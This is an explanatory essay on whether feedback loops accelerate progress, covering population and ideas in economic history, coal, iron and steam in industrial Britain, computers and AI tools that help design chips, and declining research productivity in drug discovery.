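In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, questions the case for smooth acceleration. Garfinkel argues that the early data are too poor to support it and that a few separate jumps in growth explain the record about as well.

The data are poor. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the population figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman uses error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. The output data are no better. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Between the few later income estimates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. For most of history, the output series largely repeats the population series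 and can't serve as independent confirmation.

The apparent acceleration in population growth after AD 1 depends on one uncertain estimate. In the table above, growth doubles from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.073% in the sixteen centuries after it, assuming that 170 million people were alive in AD 1. Kremer's appendix also lists estimates by John Durand, whose midpoint for that year is 300 million. If that figure replaces 170 million and nothing else changes, growth is 0.043% a year before AD 1 and 0.037% after it. The farming era then looks like one long period of growth at a constant rate, as in Hanson's account. When Garfinkel fitted population growth up to 1700 with a flexible exponent, the plausible range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1.

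Defenders of the curve have several replies. Kremer repeated the regression with three other population series, including Durand's, and growth rose with population in all of them, although modern figures strongly influence those results too. Roodman's argument requires only that B be above zero, not that it equal 1. He also multiplied and divided the early figures by factors of up to 2.7, and the date at which the curve reaches infinity moved by no more than four years. This test is limited because it moves all the early figures in the same direction, while an error in just one of them is enough to create or hide an acceleration.

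The centuries just before industrialization are better evidence that growth sped up gradually. World population grew by 0.25% a year between 1600 and 1800, several times its earlier rate, and coal and factories contributed little to that. But potatoes and maize had recently arrived from the Americas, and this one-off gain in crops could explain some of the faster growth.

Whether growth followed a curve or came in jumps also has only a limited effect on forecasts. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, points out that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than anything before it either way, and that if it began with a jump, there might be another. Roodman adds that an endless series of Hanson's jumps, each faster than the last, would reach infinity, as the curve does.

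If growth followed a smooth curve, the feedback loop between people and ideas produced the acceleration by itself. If growth came in jumps, the loop may only have kept growth going within each era, while something else, such as the start of farming, raised the rate. The figures before 1500 are too uncertain to show which happened, but growth was clearly much faster in 1900 than in 1500, and faster in both years than before farming.

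### How the loop broke

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Kremer's regression line implies growth of about 4% a year for a world of 8 billion people, roughly four times the 2020 rate.

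Prosperity caused this interruption, unlike earlier ones, which were caused by disasters. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests killed enormous numbers of people, but the survivors still had more children when they had more food, so the loop resumed.

Kremer explains the change with a fuller version of the model, in which population takes time to respond to food. Technology improves faster and faster as population grows, but people can only have children so quickly, so output eventually outgrows population and income per person starts to rise for good. At low incomes, extra money speeds up population growth because fewer people die young. At higher incomes, it slows growth because parents' time is worth more, women can earn more outside the home, and families spend more on educating each child. The shift from high birth and death rates to low ones is called the demographic transition.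 In this account, the feedback between population and technology ended because it accelerated until incomes were high enough to slow population growth.

People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output, but the third link has failed because extra output now makes people richer instead of increasing the population. In the example above, a 1% improvement in technology raised population by about 3%, but that effect has since dropped to zero or below. This breaks the loop, although *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that AI able to replace workers could restore it.

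Once technology stopped driving population growth, technological progress continued but no longer accelerated. With Kremer's r of 2 and population growth of 1% a year, technology improves by a steady 2% a year in the long run. That rate now depends on population growth, which is determined outside the feedback loop.

The American record fits this only in part. Income per person in the United States has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman takes this as a reason to doubt that population explains steady growth, and he leaves open the possibility that the last two centuries are a pause in a longer acceleration. But one country's population is the wrong measure, since Americans also use ideas from other countries. Kremer makes the same point about Belgium, which was rich because it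 could apply other countries' inventions, not because it had many inventors of its own.

The number of researchers can also grow faster than the population if a growing share of people go into research. This can make up for slower population growth for a long time, but not indefinitely, because the share can't pass 100%. Even in the United Nations' high projection from 2019, population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100. With an r of 2 and a constant share of people in research, that growth would support technological progress of 1.4% a year.

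## Coal, iron and steam in industrial Britain

Kremer's model treats technology as a single quantity, but feedback can also occur between particular materials and machines. In Britain from about 1700, coal, iron and steam engines each made the others cheaper. British records are good enough for economists to estimate how much steam added to growth.

### How the loop worked

Deep coal mines filled with water, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped out a mine near Dudley in the English Midlands. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the fuel consumption of such engines at about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. This was extremely wasteful, but it hardly mattered at a mine, which had plenty of coal too poor to sell.

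More coal helped ironmakers, who had depended on woodland for charcoal. In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron at Coalbrookdale with coke, which is coal baked to drive off impurities. Most other ironmakers switched to coke only after 1750. In 1784 Henry Cort patented a way to make wrought iron using coal.

Better ironworking then improved the engine. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot, and needed only about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. But the piston had to fit the cylinder closely, and nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. As Rosenberg recounts in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), Watt's first cylinder was a piece of tin hammered into shape around a wooden block, with felt, paper and oiled rags to fill the gaps. The ironmaster John Wilkinson, who had patented a machine for boring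 cannon in 1774, solved the problem in 1775 with a new boring mill. One of Watt's first two commercial engines, in 1776, blew air into Wilkinson's furnaces, so the improved engine was now helping to make iron.

Railways added to the feedback between coal, iron and steam because locomotives burned coal, ran on iron rails and made both materials cheaper to move. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, mainly to carry coal, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway followed in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. The effect of railways on this feedback was probably weaker than it looks, since canals already carried coal cheaply. Crafts cites research that railways did little to change where industry was located, because Birmingham and Manchester had grown up around canals.

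Each trip around this loop took decades. Watt's first commercial engines came more than 60 years after Newcomen's engine, and the first public steam railway came about 50 years after that.

### How much steam added to growth

Crafts measured steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. For factory and mine engines between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year and the engines' owners received about 1.2% of national income, so the extra engines added 0.06 percentage points a year (5.2% of 1.2%). Steam power also became cheaper, which by 1870 saved an amount equal to 1.2% of national income, or another 0.06 points a year over the 20 years. Railways added 0.26 points and steamships 0.03, for a total of 0.41 points a year.

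| Period | Growth in steam power per worker (% a year) | Fall in the real cost of steam power (% a year) | Steam's total contribution to labour productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | about 0 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.31 |

The first two columns of figures cover only stationary engines, while the last includes railways and ships. Steam had its largest effect between 81 and 101 years after Watt's patent, whereas electricity gave its largest boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

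Steam power per worker grew at a nearly constant rate for 150 years. The cost of steam power fell quickly after Watt, hardly at all for the next 30 years, quickly again in the mid-nineteenth century, and more slowly after that. This looks like steady growth with two spurts, one from Watt's design and one from high-pressure steam, rather than a feedback loop that kept accelerating.

These figures leave out some of the loop's effects. If cheap coal improved ironmaking, or steam power led factory owners to reorganize production, the gain doesn't count as steam's contribution. Crafts argues that such spillovers were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks spillovers may have been much larger later. Including them would probably strengthen his conclusion that steam's main effect came late, and could also raise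 steam's total contribution, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Whether British growth sped up

Economists no longer think that British productivity surged in the early nineteenth century. Estimates that Charles Feinstein published in 1981 had total factor productivity growing by 0.2% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 1.3% between 1801 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut the second figure to 0.35% in 1992. *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) explains that the older output figures relied on an unsuitable price index to correct for inflation, and that an older index of industrial production gave too much weight to cotton.

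Antràs and Voth checked the lower estimates with different data. If an economy becomes more productive, it can pay more for labour, land and capital, so they estimated productivity from wages, rents and the return on capital instead of quantities produced. They also found slow growth. More recent output data lower the figure for 1800 to 1830 further, to 0.19% a year, according to Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*. His revised figures for output and labour are as follows:

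| Period | Total output (% a year) | Hours worked (% a year) | Output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 1.06 |

The growth rate of total output more than tripled in about a century, stopped rising around the middle of the nineteenth century, and fell after 1873. Until 1830, almost all of the increase in the growth rate came from more hours of work. Output per hour grew hardly any faster between 1800 and 1830 than before 1760.

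Even so, keeping output per hour growing was an achievement when the population was rising so fast. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports that the earlier economy could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year. Crafts estimates that this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy, but wages rose slightly.

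Steam can't explain the growth in output per hour before 1830, when it added only 0.02 percentage points a year. Between 1830 and 1856, output per hour grew 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous three decades. Steam's contribution rose by about 0.2 points, roughly a fifth of the increase, and it accounts for a similar share of the further rise after 1856. These shares are approximate because the two sets of estimates cover slightly different periods and figures for hours worked are unreliable this far back.

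The later slowdown had other causes too. Growth in output per hour fell by a full percentage point after 1873, while steam's contribution fell by only 0.1 points. *Sooner than you think* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) also concludes that the end of the steam age did not cause the slowdown.

Productivity in England had also begun to grow before the loop existed. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that it started rising around 1600, more than a century before Newcomen's engine, and grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output to the declining importance of land, which had limited production when the economy was mostly agricultural.

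### Cotton, and how bottlenecks guide invention

In cotton, inventors removed one bottleneck after another. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let a weaver work faster and so use more yarn than spinners could easily supply. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from about 1764, and Richard Arkwright's water frame, from 1769, made yarn much faster. Weavers then became scarce, and in 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom.

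Rosenberg uses this sequence to explain how imbalances between machines, which he calls focusing devices, direct invention. When one machine outruns the next, everyone in the factory can see where the problem is, and nobody can make full use of the faster machine until someone solves it. The profit motive alone doesn't give engineers such a specific target, because a business gains equally from saving a pound on labour, fuel or materials.

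Strikes had the same effect. When skilled spinners in Manchester went on strike in 1825, manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented a spinning machine that needed less skill to run. After a strike by boiler-makers, William Fairbairn patented a riveting machine in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy using it could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed by hand in a 12-hour day.

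The solution can also go well beyond the original problem. From 1900, tools made of a new steel could cut metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute instead of about 20, but existing lathes could not withstand the strain. Over the next decade or so, manufacturers made lathes heavier and stronger and added gears that let the operator change speed by moving a lever.

This is good support for the optimistic view that bottlenecks attract the effort that removes them. It is weaker support for the idea that they disappear quickly:

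| Bottleneck | When it appeared | What removed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarn for faster looms | 1733 | Spinning jenny, about 1764, and water frame, 1769 | 31 to 36 years |
| Weavers for machine-spun yarn | 1769 | Power loom, 1785 | 16 years to invent, about 80 to replace most hand-loom weavers |
| Accurate cylinders for Watt's engine | 1769 | Wilkinson's boring mill, 1775 | 6 years |
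| Boilers for high-pressure engines in textile mills | Early 1800s | Lancashire boiler, early 1840s | About 40 years |

The start dates for the bottlenecks are approximate because inventions could take decades to spread, as the flying shuttle did. The power loom also spread slowly. In figures that Crafts quotes, the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, 35 years after Cartwright's patent, and fell to 43,000 only by 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. Wartime inflation explains some of the rise, and the influx of new weavers probably explains some of the fall. Manufacturers could keep expanding in the meantime by hiring more people, but this depends on a supply of workers from outside the feedback loop.

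High-pressure steam doesn't fit the optimistic view well, because the feedback loop itself weakened the incentive to make engines more efficient. In Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, engineers developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. By the early 1830s their improvements saved £84,300 worth of coal a year. Mill owners in Lancashire had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so the new engines weren't worth the extra cost to them. The yearly cost of one horsepower in a Manchester mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830.

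Rosenberg warns that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". Most of his examples are problems that someone solved, but he mentions one that nobody did, which was making armour that could withstand guns. Armour made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds, and by the middle of the next century foot soldiers commonly wore nothing stronger than leather. He also suggests that imbalances did less to advance farming because farmers rarely had the training to solve the technical problems they noticed.

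### What limited the loop

Steam spread slowly because water power was often just as good. Britain's steam engines did not match its water wheels in total power until 1830, when the engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Even between 1870 and 1910, owners of stationary engines received about 2.2% of national income. With a share that small, doubling the number of engines per worker adds little to output.

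Most of the economy also used little steam power. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used practically none. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851. The sectors that steam did not reach limited the growth of the economy as a whole.

Better engines gradually brought steam into new areas. Early steamships needed so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1838 a steamship crossed the Atlantic without stopping for the first time, but in 1870 the longest profitable voyage was still about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamships could profitably sail from Britain to East Asia. Shipping therefore added more to growth after 1870 than before, while the railways' contribution was shrinking.

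Engines became harder to improve. Ships' engines used about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early 1850s and half that by 1870. The next halving, to 1.25 pounds, took until 1914.

By then steam engines were fairly close to their physical limit. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the share of heat an engine can turn into work depends on the temperatures between which it runs. The best ships' engines of 1914 used steam at about 200 pounds per square inch and roughly 200°C. With a condenser at 40°C, no engine could turn more than about a third of that heat into work. Burning 1.25 pounds of good coal per horsepower-hour corresponds to an efficiency of about 16%, compared with less than 1% for Newcomen's engines. Even a perfect engine at that steam temperature would only have halved coal consumption again. Raising the limit required hotter steam, and therefore boilers and metals that could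 withstand it.

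## Computers that help design better chips

Computer chips have improved far faster than steam engines did, and engineers use them to design better chips. In 1971 Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of the company's first microprocessor largely by hand. A large chip now holds tens of billions, and nobody could lay one out without computers. Engineers write code that describes what the chip should do. Software then turns that description into a network of logic gates, finds a place for each gate and routes the wires between them. Other programs simulate the design to catch mistakes before manufacturing.

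Chip factories also depend on computers. The factories print circuits onto silicon by projecting light in the pattern of a mask, and many features are so small that the image blurs. Software therefore distorts the mask so that the blurred image has the right shape. In 2023 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced software that runs this calculation on its own chips, and the manufacturer TSMC has since put it into production. Other programs look for defects and adjust the factory's machines while they run.

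The best-known record of progress in chips is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes steady growth and does not settle whether the feedback between computers and chip design has ever produced more than that.

### The claim that computing accelerates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Kurzweil attributed the acceleration to feedback, since each stage of technology provides better tools for the next, and gave computer-aided design as an example. In a talk published by Edge, he added that designing a computer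 had become much quicker.

However, the design loop does not produce acceleration in his own model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁ × W

yearly gain in W = c₂ × V

Together these make the growth rate of W equal to the constant c₁ × c₂. His assumptions amount to r = 1 in the one-technology formula. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, states the same result.

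To make the growth rate rise, he added a third quantity, N, for the money people spend on computing. The yearly gain in W is then c₂ × N × V, so the growth rate is proportional to N and rises as long as spending does. The solution printed in the 2001 essay mistakenly shows the growth rate rising linearly, but the equations, solved correctly, give the exponential rise he describes. The acceleration in this model therefore comes from a growing outside input, and it would stop if spending levelled off. The feedback could sustain it only if better computers themselves generated the extra money.

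The data don't fit the claim well either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation from 1850 to 2006 in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, using 235 observations of machines. The cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion, nearly all of it after the Second World War. Before 1945 the estimated decline was only 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the early data are poor. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

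For later years, *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) matches chips' prices to their scores on standard tests. The table combines the two sets of estimates and compares them with the formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines.

| Period | What was measured | Years for the cost to halve | Years according to Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Whole computers | 1.5 | 2.2 |
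| 1955–1965 | Whole computers | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Whole computers | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Whole computers | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Whole computers | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Whole computers | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015 | General-purpose processors | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | General-purpose processors | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics processors | 3.7 | 1.0 |

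Progress in computing sped up around 1945 and again around 1985, and slowed in between. The first speedup came from replacing mechanical parts and relays with electronics. It can't have come from computers helping to design computers, because there were hardly any yet. Design software is a more plausible cause of the second, since it was spreading through the industry at the time, but the timing alone is weak evidence, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown that came before. In 2001, anyone looking back over the previous fifteen years had some reason to think progress was accelerating.

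Until about 2004, a smaller transistor also used proportionally less power, a regularity engineers call Dennard scaling. Chipmakers could double the number of transistors in the same area and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. When this scaling ended, heat limited clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, which helps with work that can run in parallel but much less with a single long task. In the tests Coyle and Hampton used, gains in single-task speed slowed soon after 2005, while the total work a chip could do kept improving at its old pace until about 2015.

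The table's figures for general-purpose processors use a test of total work, which gives relatively favorable results for modern chips. One of the other measures shows that the cost of computing rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the pandemic chip shortages may have contributed, so prices in those years are an imperfect guide to the technology.

Progress in computing slowed even after a new kind of chip took over, although engineers had better design software and far more computing power than in the 1990s. Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to end by 2019, argued that each method of building computers follows an S-shaped curve and that a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limits. The nearest thing to such a successor is the graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of simple calculations at once and now trains most AI models. Progress in GPUs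 slowed less than in conventional processors, but the cost of computing on them fell about 70-fold between 2006 and 2022, while Kurzweil's formula implies a fall of more than 50,000-fold.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law held up for longer than the growth in clock speeds did, but the industry sustained it by adding researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research each doubling took. They calculated an "effective number" of researchers by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers by the average pay of highly skilled workers. They then defined research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by that number.

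Transistor density grew steadily, by about 35% a year, between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew more than eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year. The steady growth in density is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's equations. If research effort takes the place of spending in his model, the growth rate should also have risen about eighteenfold.

Bloom and colleagues found the same decline in nearly every area they studied. Research productivity in the American economy as a whole fell by about 5% a year from the 1930s. For corn yields, it fell by 6% to 10% a year, depending on how much agricultural research they counted. Nintil, a blog about science and economics, cites a later paper that applied the method outside the United States and found a similar result.

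By this measure, chips did no better than farming. Yet Davidson and colleagues estimate an r of 5 for chips from the same data, higher than for any other sector in the study. Research productivity fell in both sectors, but chips improved much more for each increase in research effort. Effort on chips grew by about 6.7% a year and density by 35%, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. Corn yields grew by well under 2% a year, while research effort on corn grew several times as fast.

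The same comparison in terms of β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, looks like this:

| Technology | β | r (1/β) | Research effort needed after one doubling to keep growing at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.1 | 0.3 | 8.6 times as much |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 23 to 147 times as much |

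Improving chips came to take eighteen times the effort because they went through more than 21 doublings, each slightly harder than the last. American productivity doubled only a couple of times with a comparable increase in effort.

*Must-Read*, a short comment from the think tank Equitable Growth, made a related objection to an earlier draft, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. Chips had by then become about 32 million times as dense. *Must-Read* argued that it was unsurprising for the doubling from 32 million to 64 million to take 25 times as many people as the first doubling. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding over a million times as many transistors to a given area as during the first doubling. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it does not affect the measurements, and relative growth is still the right measure for a feedback loop.

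### Whether the returns are really that high

Hardware has so much weight in Davidson and colleagues' condition that an error in its r would greatly affect the result. There are reasons to think an r of 5 is too high for today's chips.

For AI, the cost of computing matters more than chip density, and it has fallen more slowly than density has risen. If research effort kept growing at 6.7% a year, the GPU figures from Coyle and Hampton imply an r of about 4.9 before 2015 and 2.8 after it. For general-purpose processors, r falls to about 1.8. These estimates are crude because chip prices also depend on demand and profit margins, but they are all above 1. With an r of 2.8 instead of 5, AI would have to do about 36% of hardware research, rather than 20%, for that loop to accelerate by itself.

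The measure of effort also leaves out the feedback from better computers to chip research. Dividing research spending by wages treats a million dollars of computer time the same as a million dollars of engineers' time. Computers became enormously cheaper relative to engineers, so the work that a research budget bought grew faster than the budget. If computers did a tenth of the research tasks throughout, could substitute fairly easily for people, and improved by 35% a year, then effective effort grew by about 10% a year instead of 6.7%, and r is 3.4. With a share of a tenth, the strength of the loop would have been about 0.34, well short of the 1 needed for acceleration. That would fit the record, in which computers were indispensable to chip design and growth stayed steady for four decades.

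Other errors could push the estimate up. Nintil objects that the research data combine Intel and the equipment makers with companies such as Qualcomm, Broadcom and TSMC. Much of Qualcomm's research concerns phones and wireless signals and does not increase transistor density. If research of that kind grew faster than the rest, the effort behind Moore's law grew by less than eighteenfold and the true r is higher than 5.

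An r between 2 and 5 seems a more reasonable summary than any single figure. That range describes the past, when it was always physically possible to make the next generation of transistors smaller, but some parts of a transistor are now only a few dozen atoms across.

### AI joins the design team

For most of this history, computers did calculations that engineers had specified in detail. Around 2020, AI began to take over some of the engineers' decisions, though the best-known case is also the most disputed.

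Google's AlphaChip arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, before other software fills in the small parts. It places one block at a time on a grid, then receives a score for the finished layout based on the length of the wires, how crowded they are and how tightly the parts are packed. It learns by trial and error to raise the score, and it trains on earlier designs first so that it improves with experience. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months. Google used AlphaChip for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that train its AI models.

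Outside researchers had trouble confirming this. Google had published only part of the code, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing pieces and compared the method with alternatives in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did as well or better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued separately that the original paper lacked the data and comparisons needed to support its claims.

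Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), arguing that Cheng and colleagues had not let the system practise on earlier designs, had used far less computing power and had stopped the training too soon. Google also noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. By then, Google had used AlphaChip in three successive generations of TPUs. It used AlphaChip for 10 blocks in the first generation and 25 in the third, where the wires were 6.2% shorter than in human designs.

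The point about practice is serious, since learning from earlier designs was the method's main idea. A company is also unlikely to keep using a bad tool on chips this expensive. But neither argument shows that AlphaChip beats the best commercial software, because outsiders can't run that comparison on Google's designs. The dispute matters less to the feedback loop than the size of the gain. Wires that are 6% shorter save some power and time, but a chip generation normally brings improvements many times larger.

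AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a more direct example of this feedback because it used Google's Gemini models to improve both the training of later Gemini models and the chips they would run on. The system uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, keeps the best and repeats. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues reported that it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and Google's engineers checked that the circuit still worked and adopted the change. It also made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster on average.

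The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the kernel must have accounted for about a twentieth of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instant, training would have been only about 5% shorter. This is a small example of the two-step bottleneck from the theory. Getting past it requires improving many routines, which such a system can at least attempt with little effort.

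By 2026, AI agents were attempting whole chip designs. The startup Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, took a 219-word specification for a simple processor and produced a complete layout in 12 hours without human help. The layout used design rules made for academic research, so no factory could have manufactured it, and the processor was far simpler than an AI chip. Even so, the agent did every stage of the design, whereas AlphaChip did only one. Goldie and Mirhoseini have left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips that better AI will run on. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026, based on what they expect it to achieve.

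### What design cannot speed up

A finished chip design is a computer file. Turning it into a working chip takes a factory, and AI has so far sped up manufacturing much less than design.

A silicon wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory, passing through roughly a thousand steps. If the chips have a fault that the simulations missed, engineers correct the design and wait for new wafers. The same delay applies to research on manufacturing. A team that has to see the finished wafers before choosing its next experiment can go through only about four rounds a year, however many researchers it has. It can run more variants at once and stop some wafers early to inspect them, but every variant takes up factory capacity that could be used to make chips for sale.

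New factories and equipment take longer still. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest chip features. It shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but the first mass-market chips made with the technology did not appear until 2019.

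The time it takes to manufacture, test and prepare a chip for sale limits the benefit of designing it faster. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to complete these steps. If AI reduced the design time to nothing, the cycle would shrink from 30 months to 12, making it two and a half times as fast. Each generation might also be better, because engineers could compare thousands of designs instead of a few.

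Better simulation is the most plausible way to avoid the delays in the factory. If engineers could predict how a new material or process would behave, they could do more of the work on computers and make fewer trial wafers. Chipmakers already simulate a great deal, but they have to check the results against real wafers. This is most necessary for untried processes, which researchers developing new chips spend their time on.

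### Forethought's odds for the three loops

Forethought roughly estimated the probability that each of its three loops, on its own, would make progress accelerate once AI, and robots where necessary, could do all the work involved. Its estimates were about 50% for AI software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

The software figure is lowest because returns there seem to be close to the threshold of 1. Returns for chip technology have historically been far above it. The 65% figure is lower than an r of 5 might suggest, which makes sense given how much progress has slowed in the cost data and how close transistors are to atomic size.

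Chip production can keep growing without new ideas. If twice as many factories, robots and AI systems can build twice as many more in the same time, the stock grows at a constant percentage rate even when technology doesn't improve. Any improvement in technology raises that rate. This is a strong argument and explains why production gets the highest odds, but it also requires assuming the most. Machines would have to do everything from mining and power generation to repairing ASML's equipment. Supplies of ore, land and energy would also have to grow, or technology would have to improve quickly enough to make up for their scarcity.

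The three figures are judgments, and they aren't independent, because all three loops depend on AI taking over essentially all of the relevant work. If it can't, all three could easily fail to accelerate. Treating the figures as independent would give a chance of about 96% that at least one loop accelerates, which overstates it.

The slower feedback loops also have better odds. Software can change within days, a new chip takes years, and expanding production means waiting for factories to be built. Suppose a factory takes four years to build, and each working factory produces enough to start one more every year. The number of factories then doubles every 2.3 years. If each could start ten more every year instead, doubling would still take about a year, because each new factory would need four years of construction before it could contribute.

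## Drug discovery: better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

The tools of drug research, like those of chip research, have improved enormously, but each dollar of research spending bought fewer and fewer new drugs. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years, falling roughly a hundredfold in total.

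In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while the industry spent far more to get them.

### How much the tools improved

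Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, repeat the 2012 paper's list of improvements:

| Tool | Improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | About 800 times as many drug-like molecules per chemist per year | 1980s and 1990s |
| Screening compounds against a protein | A tenth of the cost | From the mid-1990s |
| Working out a protein's structure with X-rays | A thousandth of the labour or less | 50 years to 2012 |
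| Databases of protein structures | 300 times as many entries | 25 years to 2012 |
| DNA sequencing | Over a billion times as fast | From the 1970s |

Sequencing has the best cost record. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked costs at the centres it funds since 2001. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which reproduces the series, lists the cost of a human genome as about $95 million in September 2001, $3 million in January 2008 and $500 in 2022. That is a 190,000-fold fall, compared with about 1,300-fold if the cost had halved every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

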